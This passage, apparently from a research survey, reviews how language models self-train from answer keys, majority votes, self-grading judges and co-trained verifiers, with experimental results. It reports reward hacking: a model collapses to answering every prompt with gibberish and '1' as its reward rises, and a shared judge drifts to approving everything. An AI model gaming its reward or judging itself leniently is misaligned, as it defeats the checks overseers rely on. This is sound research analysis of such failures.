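STaR's hints are another response. On CommonsenseQA, hints let the model write reasoning for a further 8.5% of the training questions, and accuracy was 3.7 points higher. On GSM8K, they added only 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy was 0.6 points higher. Hints also weaken the check, because a model that has seen the answer 408 can write any argument that ends in 408 and still match the key. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that hints substantially increased the number of solutions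 with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and they did not use hints.

Training on easier problems can also help a model solve harder ones. In STaR's addition experiments without hints, the model did poorly on numbers of a given length until it had mastered numbers one digit shorter. A problem that yields no training data in one round may therefore yield some in a later one.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

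A solution that computes 17 × 20 as 330 and 17 × 4 as 78, then adds them to get 408, would pass a check against the answer key for 17 × 24. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sorts solutions with flawed reasoning and correct final answers into those with leaps that skip intermediate work, unjustified assumptions, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one example, a model calculates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847 and still gets the right final answer.

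The share of flawed solutions among accepted ones depends on how often the model reasons well and how often it gets lucky:

flawed share = lucky right answers / (sound right answers + lucky right answers)

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. On a five-option question, the guesses are right in another 18% of attempts, so 64% of the accepted solutions are flawed. If the answer is a number that guesses get right 1% of the time, the flawed share is 8%. Hard problems and multiple-choice questions should therefore produce the worst training data.

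Measurements of flawed reasoning agree with the first half of this prediction. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, describes a manual check of one model's solutions to 100 MATH problems. About 8% of the right answers had incomplete or wrong reasoning. The rate was below 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though the 30% figure is based on at most 20 solutions. The researchers also inspected problems that the model had answered correctly only once in 256 attempts, and estimated that 30% of those correct answers had flawed reasoning. Heavy sampling therefore reaches harder problems but produces worse training data.

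Better models still make such errors, but less often. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) compared models specialised in mathematics and found that the flawed share fell as accuracy rose, then levelled off at about 20%. An automatic scorer judged the steps, so some of that 20% may be the scorer's mistakes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger models on 32 questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). These rates are not typical, because the researchers had picked questions on which every right answer from a baseline model had flawed reasoning.

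Whether flawed solutions harm training seems to depend on how common they are. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more right answers, the model's written steps for addition became meaningless and its progress stalled. Yuan and colleagues sampled with similar randomness, as did Singh and colleagues, and their models still improved. One likely reason is that these models started out much stronger, so fewer of their right answers came from luck. Zelikman and colleagues also offer modest evidence that answer-checked training can improve reasoning. They showed 20 crowdworkers explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and the workers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. But the workers ranked explanations by how well they seemed to justify the answer, so persuasive writing could raise a ranking as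 well as sound logic.

### Checking the steps

The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Yuan and colleagues' Python program did this for arithmetic and would have rejected 17 × 20 = 330, but it could not detect a correct calculation that was irrelevant to the question.

*ReST-MCTS* (2024) trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, alongside the model that writes the solutions. A tree search uses the scores to decide which partial solutions to extend, and the best complete solutions become training data for both models. The method beat other forms of self-training in mathematics, but its designers had not yet shown that it works in other subjects or on tasks without known answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* proposes rewards that grade the reasoning against a rubric. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*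 (2025) describes V-STaR, which trains a separate verifier that learns from the wrong solutions STaR discards.

DeepSeek rejected learned rewards for reasoning tasks, for both final answers and individual steps, because a generator can learn to exploit them. It also excluded mathematical proofs from training because their correctness is hard to determine. A formal proof checker avoids both problems, but only for questions stated formally.

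### What these gains say about self-judgement

The answer key is an external check, so none of these gains show that a model judges its own answers well. On GSM8K, Song and colleagues found that filtering Llama 2 7B's answers by its own written verdicts changed its accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points. When Yuan and colleagues filtered the same model's solutions with a key and trained on them, its accuracy rose by 5.9 points. The comparison is imperfect, because Yuan and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions and Song and colleagues measured filtering alone. Still, a model can learn from its own answers when a key checks them, even if filtering by its own verdicts does little for its accuracy.

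The results fit the weak form of the claim, that the quality of the judge limits each round's gain, but not the idea that self-training stops only when the judge's advantage runs out. An answer key never loses its advantage, yet LLaMA 33B gained nothing from its own solutions, and PaLM 2's accuracy on APPS fell in the second round. Yuan and colleagues point to a lack of varied solutions, and Singh and colleagues to overfitting on a small set of problems. A closed loop can stall for the same reasons, so a stall alone does not show that the model's advantage as a judge has run out.

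Training against a key may also teach a model to check its work. As R1-Zero's training went on, its answers grew longer and it reconsidered earlier steps more often, which DeepSeek calls self-verification, although the reward depended only on the result and the format. But neither change measures how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, and Lu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers. A separate dispute, which centers on pass@k, is whether the higher scores reflect new ability or more reliable use of old ability.

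## Letting the model judge its own answers

In a closed loop nobody supplies an answer key, so the model's own behaviour has to take its place. Researchers have mostly replaced the key by counting how often repeated attempts reach the same answer or by asking the model to score an answer.

### Agreement among samples

Correct solutions to a math problem all end at the same answer, while wrong solutions can end at many different ones. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this to improve answers without further training. The model wrote several chains of reasoning, and a program returned the most common final answer. Five or ten chains gave most of the benefit. The paper suggested fine-tuning on the voted answers as a next step.

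Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, took that step later the same year with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each training question, and a program kept every chain that ended in the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. After fine-tuning on these chains, the model answered 73.5% of GSM8K questions correctly in a single attempt, up from 56.5%. That was nearly as accurate as the original model's vote over 40 attempts, which scored 74.4%. Voting with the fine-tuned model scored 82.1%. Accuracy also rose by 1 to 10 points on six benchmarks outside the training data.

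The method depends on the vote share, the fraction of attempts that reach the winning answer. Huang, Gu and colleagues found that answers with a larger share were more likely to be right. Winning answers that were wrong tended to come from few attempts, so they added little to the training data.

### When the vote helps and when it does harm

In the earlier example, a model answers 17 × 24 with 408 in 40% of attempts, 308 in 20%, and scattered numbers otherwise. In a vote over 64 attempts, 408 wins about 98% of the time. On 37 × 48, which is 1,776, the model might forget the carry more often, giving 1,676 in 40% of attempts and 1,776 in 20%. A single attempt would then be right 20% of the time, but the vote would be right only about 2% of the time.

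Training on the vote gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches the winning answer and 0 to the rest. The table applies the reweighting formula from the first section with β = 1, assuming that the most common answer always wins and that training on one question does not affect another.

| Share of attempts that are right | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24, rewards from the vote | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
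| 37 × 48, rewards from the vote | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 37 × 48, rewards from a key | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 60 questions like the first and 40 like the second, rewards from the vote | 32% | 43% | 52% | 57% |

Average accuracy in the last row nearly doubles, but it can never pass 60%, because before training the right answer was the most common one on only 60 of the 100 questions. On the other 40, the model used to give the right answer one time in five, and after training it almost never does.

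In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a majority vote can fail. A small sample may by chance miss the model's most common answer, and drawing more samples fixes that. Or the most common answer may be wrong, and then more samples only make the vote more certain to choose it. They state that the second error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Their remedy, which trains more cautiously on questions where the vote is sensitive to sampling, addresses only the first error. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

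The table leaves out spillover between questions, which could help. Practice on 17 × 24 might teach the model to carry, and its majority answer to 37 × 48 might then change from wrong to right.

### Training on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that something like this happens. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, the most common one becomes the label, and 32 of the answers go into a GRPO update. The updated model then writes the answers for the next vote.

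With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. On a set of 500 MATH problems it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the same problems with the true answers. More surprisingly, on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, single attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the starting model's votes, which could not happen in the table above. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the renewed votes, which improve as the model does.

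Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH problems and 36.3% of those of middle difficulty, a pattern that a lack of ability doesn't easily explain. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in about 620 tokens. The model may have largely learned to finish its answers and stop. Rewarding agreement among samples would teach this well, since an attempt that never reaches an answer can't match the most common one.

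Zuo and colleagues also explain why training worked on the AIME, even though the answer chosen by vote was right only 37% of the time at the start. They report that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, which they call a "lucky hit". When the chosen answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly get a reward of 0.

The 92% is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that 17 of 100 answers give the same wrong number, 5 give the right one, and 78 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The vote rewards the 17 and not the 5, so training moves the model towards the wrong number and away from the right one. Yet 78 of the 100 rewards agree with the key, because the scattered answers are wrong and get no reward. A judge's overall accuracy can be high for the same reason. A better explanation for the model's improvement is that questions with wrong labels did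 little harm, since the model rarely solved them anyway, while it had a lot of room to improve on those with right labels.

### What happened when training continued

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* studies almost the same reward over longer runs and on separate training questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 answers per question, and tested it on contests outside the training data. On the MATH training problems and on 919 older AIME problems, voting did about as well as training with an answer key, and accuracy roughly doubled in both cases.

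The third set, called DAPO, had 17,398 harder competition problems. Training with voting matched training with the answer key at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with the key, and then collapsed. By step 1,200 the model answered every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Its reward jumped close to the maximum when its accuracy fell. Training on MATH ended the same way when the researchers continued for more than two passes over the data, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B, also collapsed on DAPO.

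The reward depends only on whether the attempts agree, and the surest way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every question. Zuo and colleagues had suggested that a reward drawn from the model's own votes mitigates reward hacking, meaning high scores without better work, but on DAPO the model exploited those votes.

Training on test questions did not collapse, and the researchers suspect this is because there were so few questions. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems. The model soon settled on one answer to each, so every attempt earned the same reward and there was no signal left to change the model. This comes close to the strong form of the claim, because progress stopped once training had removed the vote's advantage over a single attempt. On DAPO, a steady supply of new questions maintained the signal and pushed the model towards the constant answer.

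The two studies differ on how much test-time training improves on voting. Zuo and colleagues found a considerable margin for the 7-billion-parameter model, while *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports limited gains for the same model. The second study also tested labels from a single vote taken before training. These worked about as well as labels from votes repeated during training and made training much more stable, which counts against the idea that repeating the votes drives the improvement.

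Another remedy was to stop at the peak, which the researchers could find with 1% of the DAPO problems and their answers. This worked well, but the loop was no longer closed because it relied on an external check to decide when to stop.

### The model as a written judge

Two good essays rarely match word for word, so a model can't choose the best one by counting matching answers. It has to read and grade them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a training loop around this grading in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argue that human ratings may limit a reward model to human performance, and that a fixed reward model cannot improve along with the generator. They therefore used one model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to grade them.

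In each round, the model first writes several responses to a prompt, then scores them under a grading instruction. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reproduces one such instruction, which awards up to five points. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, and so on. The judge writes a short justification before giving the total.

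Scores become training data as preference pairs. If four responses score 4, 3, 3 and 1, the first and the last can form a pair, with the first as the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on the pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(β × (rise in log-probability of preferred − rise in log-probability of rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and both rises are relative to the model at the start of the round. Only the order of the two responses matters. If the judge has it backwards, training makes the better response less likely.

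After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Yuan, Pang and colleagues also report that its judging improved along with its answers. If so, its judging could stay ahead of its answering as training continues.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on Llama 3 8B for four rounds, with a control for response length. The AlpacaEval score rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. The first three rounds added 3.5 to 4.5 points each, and the fourth added 0.6. Responses stayed about the same length, so longer answers do not explain the gains. The small gain in the fourth round is consistent with saturation, but one round of a single run is weak evidence for it.

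There are two reasons for caution about these gains. First, Yuan, Pang and colleagues used human-ranked responses to teach the model to grade before the loop started, so it did not learn to judge entirely on its own. Second, AlpacaEval also uses a language model to compare responses, so a model trained to score well with one language model judge may do well with another partly because the two favor similar responses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, where an appealing style does not make an answer correct.

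### A judge that approves everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that uses a checklist against rules that a program can check. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements such as length limits and forbidden words. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, breaks each training prompt into a checklist. For a prompt that asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has three questions. The judge answers each with yes or no, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

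When Cohere's Command R7B served as both generator and judge, with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The judge had drifted towards approving nearly every item, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse. One of the two causes they identify is that the judge shares the generator's habits, so it is most overconfident about the responses the generator produces most easily.

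The second follows from the shared parameters. Write θ for the parameters of the model. The quantity that training raises is

measured reward = average of score_θ(response), over responses drawn from P_θ

With a separate judge, θ appears only in P_θ, so the reward can rise only if the model writes responses that score better. With a shared model, θ also appears in the score. Suppose the model meets 70% of the requirements and judges them accurately, for a reward of 0.7. It can reach 0.8 by learning to meet more requirements or by judging a third of the failed ones as met, and the objective does not favour the first. If the model eventually judges every requirement as met, every response scores 1, all advantages are zero, and the generator has nothing to learn from.

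Checklists do not protect against a judge that approves everything. Dash and colleagues prove that if the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the averaged reward is at most 1/(4K), so a long checklist smooths out random mistakes. But a judge that approves everything makes the same mistake on every item, and averaging does not remove it.

Their stabilised version changes the training in three ways:

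- The judge gives several verdicts on each item, and the share of yes verdicts decides whether the item passes.
- The model also trains as a judge, on items with known labels and on its own recent responses. A recent item enters this training as a pass if at least 75% of the verdicts were yes, and as a failure if at most 37.5% were.
- A penalty lowers the probability of yes on items that got at least one yes in a response that failed the checklist as a whole.

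The penalty must be set carefully because some of those items did pass. After 100 steps with three verdicts per item and known labels only, a strong penalty gave an IFEval score of 74.8% and a weaker one gave 75.6%. Adding the model's recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

This is a gain of about three points over the start. The runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse took 400, so it is unknown whether the safeguards hold for longer. The loop is also not fully closed, since the labels and checklists come from outside. In a related experiment with a separate judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the source of the checklists made a large difference. After 200 steps, training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists reached 82.4%, compared with 75.1% for checklists that Command R7B wrote itself.

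In another comparison that bears directly on the claim about the gap, Dash and colleagues used the starting model as a separate judge, which removes the second cause of collapse. The generator no longer collapsed, but its score after 200 steps was 73.8%, the same as at the start.

### Confident mistakes and familiar answers

A filter that keeps only answers with more than half the votes discards the answer 408, which got 40%, and keeps any error that the model makes nine times in ten. Huang, Gu and colleagues found that confident answers are right more often, so such a filter can still raise average quality, but the errors it keeps are the ones the model is least likely to stop making.

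Training then weakens the signal itself. In the table above, the winning answer's vote share rises from 40% to 93% on both questions after three rounds, although one winner is right and the other wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes the same change on DAPO, where a reward that at first tracked correctness came to track only confidence. This evidence covers only rewards based on votes. Rewards computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its own text should carry the same risk, but that is an inference by analogy.

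*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes treating the most common answer as right only when there is a strict consensus, and learning from other answers by marking them as wrong. This guards against weak majorities but not against a strong majority that is mistaken.

Written judges have a related bias towards text like their own. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a preference for similar models among the known biases of such judges, but gives no measurement. Lu and colleagues provide firmer support, finding that judges accept more wrong answers when their own solutions resemble the generator's. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation in which nine models revised drafts. The revisions improved fluency and style far more than accuracy, and moved the text towards the reviser's own way of writing instead of correcting its errors. In a closed loop,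 where a model learns from its own judgments, this preference rewards the model for becoming more like itself.

### Which tasks have gained

The best evidence that closed-loop training can produce lasting gains comes from math problems the model can already solve fairly consistently. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the researchers kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. Trained on these alone, the model did not collapse in three passes over the data and did about as well as one trained with an answer key on the full set. The same held for Qwen3-14B. The researchers caution that collapse might still occur with more training.

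Gains shrink as problems get harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on each difficulty level of MATH separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none after.

Models have gained little on questions that require specialist knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores of the six main models in the same study changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points, while on MATH they rose by 7 to 40. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. With only four options, wrong answers can't spread out, so a common misconception can easily win the vote. Voting also works poorly when several answers are right, because it rewards only the most frequent one. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to preserve the others.

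For open-ended writing, the main evidence of improvement comes from tests graded by another language model. On tests checked by a program, such as IFEval, training on the model's unaided judgement brought no gain when the judge was fixed and a large loss when it was shared. A similar pattern holds when models revise their answers without any training. Chen and colleagues report that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that unaided revision helps somewhat, mainly when the task has explicit constraints to reread. Almost every new revision system in their survey relies on an outside signal such as a solver, a search tool or an executed program.

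## Training the verifier alongside the generator

A fixed verifier can stop being useful once the generator no longer makes the errors it can catch. In the multiplication example, the verifier that overlooked the final addition had nothing left to reject after one round. One response is to train the verifier too, so that it learns to catch the errors that remain. Chen and colleagues treat this work as a separate category, with 318 of their 1,250 papers, 82% of them from 2026.

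Training a verifier requires a signal that identifies its mistakes. If that signal comes only from the same model's opinion, training may make the verifier more confident in its existing judgments. For each method below, it therefore matters where new information enters and whether the verifier stayed ahead of the generator for more than a round or two.

### Labels from an answer key

STaR discards every solution with a wrong answer. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to help train a verifier. The models were 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama. In each of three rounds, a model wrote 16 solutions to every training question from GSM8K or MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Solutions that matched the GSM8K answer key or passed the MBPP tests became training data for the generator. The researchers also paired right solutions with wrong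 ones and used DPO to train a separate verifier to prefer the right ones.

The verifier helped only at test time, when it picked the best of 64 attempts, and did not affect the generator's training. In mathematics, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with earlier self-training and verification methods, and in programming it was 4 to 12 points higher. Part of the gain over plain self-training comes from the extra attempts, since those models answered only once.

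Repeating the loop helped the verifier. Three rounds of 16 solutions gave better results than one round of 48, because each new round's mistakes came from a stronger generator. On MBPP, successive verifiers brought larger gains than successive generators, but a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues found no substantial gain from using the verifier to choose which correct solutions the generator should learn from. DPO soon made the verifier worse at solving problems, even as it got better at judging solutions.

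*RL Tango* (2025) trains the generator and verifier together by reinforcement learning, alternating between them every few training steps. The generator writes a solution in steps, and the verifier judges each step and the solution as a whole. The generator earns 1 if its answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, plus 1/K for each of its K steps that the verifier judges correct and minus 1/K for each it judges incorrect. Dividing by K stops the generator from collecting more reward by adding steps. The verifier earns 1 when its overall verdict agrees with the key, plus a smaller reward for format.

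Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to call every solution incorrect, the opposite of the always-yes collapse. If 10 solutions in 100 are right, such a verifier is correct 90 times. The remedy was to weight verdicts on right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of each. In this example, a verdict on a right solution counts three times as much as a verdict on a wrong one.

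Compared with reinforcement learning from the answer key alone, accuracy rose by an average of 25.5% in relative terms on five mathematics benchmarks and by 7.3% on four other reasoning tasks. With GRPO, accuracy on the 2025 AIME doubled. The verifier, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, located mistaken steps in the hardest mathematics problems better than Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialised mathematics model about ten times its size.

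All the outside information here comes from the answer key, which doesn't cover individual steps. The verifier learns to judge steps only as far as doing so improves its overall verdict, and a solution that reaches the right answer by luck teaches it to approve bad reasoning. *RL Tango* shows both models improving together, but it plots the generator's accuracy on test problems and the verifier's on training data, so the curves can't show whether the verifier stayed ahead of the generator. The verifier didn't need to stay ahead, because the key corrected both models in every round.

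### A judge of judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tries to improve the judge without an answer key. It builds on the self-rewarding loop, in which one model writes responses and grades them out of five. The paper hypothesizes that this loop saturates because it trains the model to write better responses but not to grade them better. It therefore has the same model play a third role, the meta-judge.

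For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and grades each one 11 times. The meta-judge then takes the response whose grades vary most, compares its written judgements two at a time, and picks the one that applies the grading instructions more accurately. It sees each pair in both orders because it may favour whichever comes first. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns the wins into scores, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgements form a DPO training pair. The method discards pairs in which the preferred judgement is too long, because the meta-judge, like the judge, favours length.

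The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates of Llama 3 8B with and without this addition. Both versions started at 25.5%, after initial training on human-ranked responses.

| Round | Self-rewarding only | With meta-judge | Judge training in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | Yes |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | Yes |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | No |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | No |

The final result is impressive for a loop that received no human data after the start. It slightly exceeds the 38.8% of a similar method whose reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 ratings. But the table only weakly supports the explanation. The judge trained only in the first two rounds, and by round three the advantage was 0.6 points. Most of the final advantage appeared in round four. The benefit of better judging might be delayed, or the differences between rounds might be partly noise.

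New information came in only once, from the human rankings. After that, the model evaluated its own judgements, so training would not have corrected a fault common to all three roles. AlpacaEval might not reveal such a fault either, since its judge is another language model.

### Proofs, where there is no key to consult

An answer key is of little use for grading a proof, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. They argue that the lack of a generation–verification gap was holding back further progress on proofs written in ordinary language, so they set out to create one.

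They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis and a score, with the reward

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a bad proof the correct score of 0 for made-up reasons. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and these scores were used to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems named in an analysis exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier's score became a third factor in the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores, but the meta-verifier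 measured this rise, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it.

The generator starts from the trained verifier's parameters. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

The generator's assessment of its own proof scores well if it predicts the verifier's score and gives real reasons. A fatally flawed proof presented as correct earns nothing, but the same proof with an honest account of its flaws earns up to 0.24. A correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1. The model therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it answers. Shao and colleagues added this reward for self-assessment because the generator, when asked to check its own proof, tended to rate it correct even when the separate verifier easily found the flaw.

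As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and expert scoring becomes slower. In the last two training iterations an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Several meta-verifications check every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score. If no reported problem survives, the proof counts as correct. The procedure leaves out the unclear cases.

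The labels then train the verifier to notice in one reading what it used to notice only in some readings. If it finds a certain flaw in 20% of readings, it has a 97% chance of finding it at least once in sixteen, so the proof can become a training example of a flaw that the verifier usually misses. Better proofs can therefore give the verifier harder training examples. But if the verifier never finds a proof's flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the verifier learns to approve it with more confidence.

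Expert scores supplied outside information in the early iterations. The last two iterations had none apart from spot checks, which Shao and colleagues say showed good agreement with expert judgement, though they don't give a figure.

For each problem, the finished system kept a pool of 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. According to the mathematicians who graded its proofs, it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it solved fully, its proof had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. These results are good evidence that the verifier was still useful to the generator at the end of training, and the best evidence so far that a trained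 verifier can keep up for more than two rounds. But the evaluation covers only the final model, so it doesn't show whether the verifier's lead grew or shrank during training.

### Learning to find errors with the solution in view

Expert scores are expensive, and an answer key can show a verifier that a solution is wrong but not where. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a cheaper way to train the verifier to find mistakes. A model that can't find the mistake in a plausible solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan therefore train the verifier to imitate what it would have written had it seen the correct solution.

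The verifier reads a problem and an attempted solution, then writes a verdict and a short explanation. For each token it writes, training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt. A second term in the objective rewards verdicts that match the answer key. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

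Training the verifier on its own text matters. It did not improve when Wu and Raghunathan fine-tuned it on the teacher's explanations. They suggest that such a verifier drifts from the teacher's wording when it writes alone, which leads to situations that its training did not cover.

Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. They made two sets of competition problems from DAPO. "Hard" contained problems the model solved in less than 20% of 32 attempts, and "Hardest" contained those it never solved in 32 attempts. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 in each set. In the test, the generator answered, the verifier commented, and the generator revised, for up to 20 rounds or until the verifier accepted.

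With an untrained verifier, the loop soon stalled, and the verifier's scores kept rising while accuracy did not. Final accuracy on Hard was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On Hardest, it was 5.5% with the trained verifier. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% on Hard and 2.7% on Hardest without a verifier. The effect was much larger on difficult science questions. Accuracy on the hardest set was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one.

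Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly. Adding a meta-verifier, as Shao and colleagues did, also had little effect, but this was not a fair test of their method because Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 in place of the original meta-verifier.

One example shows what the verifier learned. A sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the previous 2020. The generator assumed the limit was the plain average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010, but the correct answer is 1347. The untrained verifier accepted 1010, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. The trained verifier's comments are not always sound. On a problem about a slow watch, it called an elapsed time of 140 hours wrong and then gave 140 hours as the right value.

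To measure the value of the comments separately, Wu and Raghunathan supplied correct verdicts from the answer key and varied only the comments. On Hard, the untrained verifier's comments added 5.2 points over just saying that the answer was wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

### Training the generator inside the loop

The same researchers then used the verifier to train the generator. They began with a generator that had already trained on the answer key until its accuracy stopped rising. In the new stage, which they call verifier-in-the-loop training, the verifier stayed fixed while the generator answered, received the verifier's comments and revised its answer. The generator's reward was 1 if its last answer matched the key.

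The generator improved even on its first attempts, made before it received any comments. Their accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard and from 10.7% to 14.7% on Hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, makes it less clear that the better verifier caused this. The figures are averages over the two problem sets.

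| Further training after the plateau | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Start from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Comments from the model itself, with no verifier training | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Comments from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Comments the model wrote without verifier training account for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. That version used no reference solutions. Most of the first-attempt gain therefore came from practice at revising answers. The trained verifier mattered more when comments were also available at test time, adding about four points.

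The version without reference solutions was still not a closed loop, since every reward depended on the answer key. Wu and Raghunathan's explanation for the method is that comments give the generator additional context for earning a verifiable reward. That would fit the limit described earlier, that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. A comment can prompt a revision that happens to be right and earns a reward. If so, the comments could be inaccurate on average and still help, as long as they led to some correct answers that the model would not otherwise have sampled.

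Wu and Raghunathan ran one iteration of generator training with a frozen verifier. They suggest that better generators could supply harder attempts to train the next verifier, but they did not test this. Their results show that a verifier can take a generator past a plateau once, but it is unknown whether a retrained verifier would do so again.

### The variance inequality

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* asks in general terms how good the judging has to be. It treats training as a series of small steps in the model's parameters. Let g* be the direction that would raise the model's true ability fastest. The actual step is an imperfect version of it:

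actual direction = ρ × g* + generation noise + verification noise + bias

Here ρ measures how well the judge's scores agree with true quality. Generation noise comes from the luck of which answers the model happens to sample, and verification noise from random errors by the judge. Write η for the size of the step, L for an upper limit on how sharply the ability curve bends, and SNR for a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of g* divided by the variance of the noise. The step can then be expected to improve the model if

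ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR of generation + 1/SNR of verification)

The left side measures the benefit of moving in roughly the right direction. The right side measures the harm from overshooting, which grows with the noise. Suppose ρ is 0.8, ηL is 0.2 and both ratios are 0.2. The right side is then 0.1 × (0.64 + 5 + 5), or about 1.06, and the condition fails. A noiseless verifier reduces the right side to about 0.56, and the condition holds.

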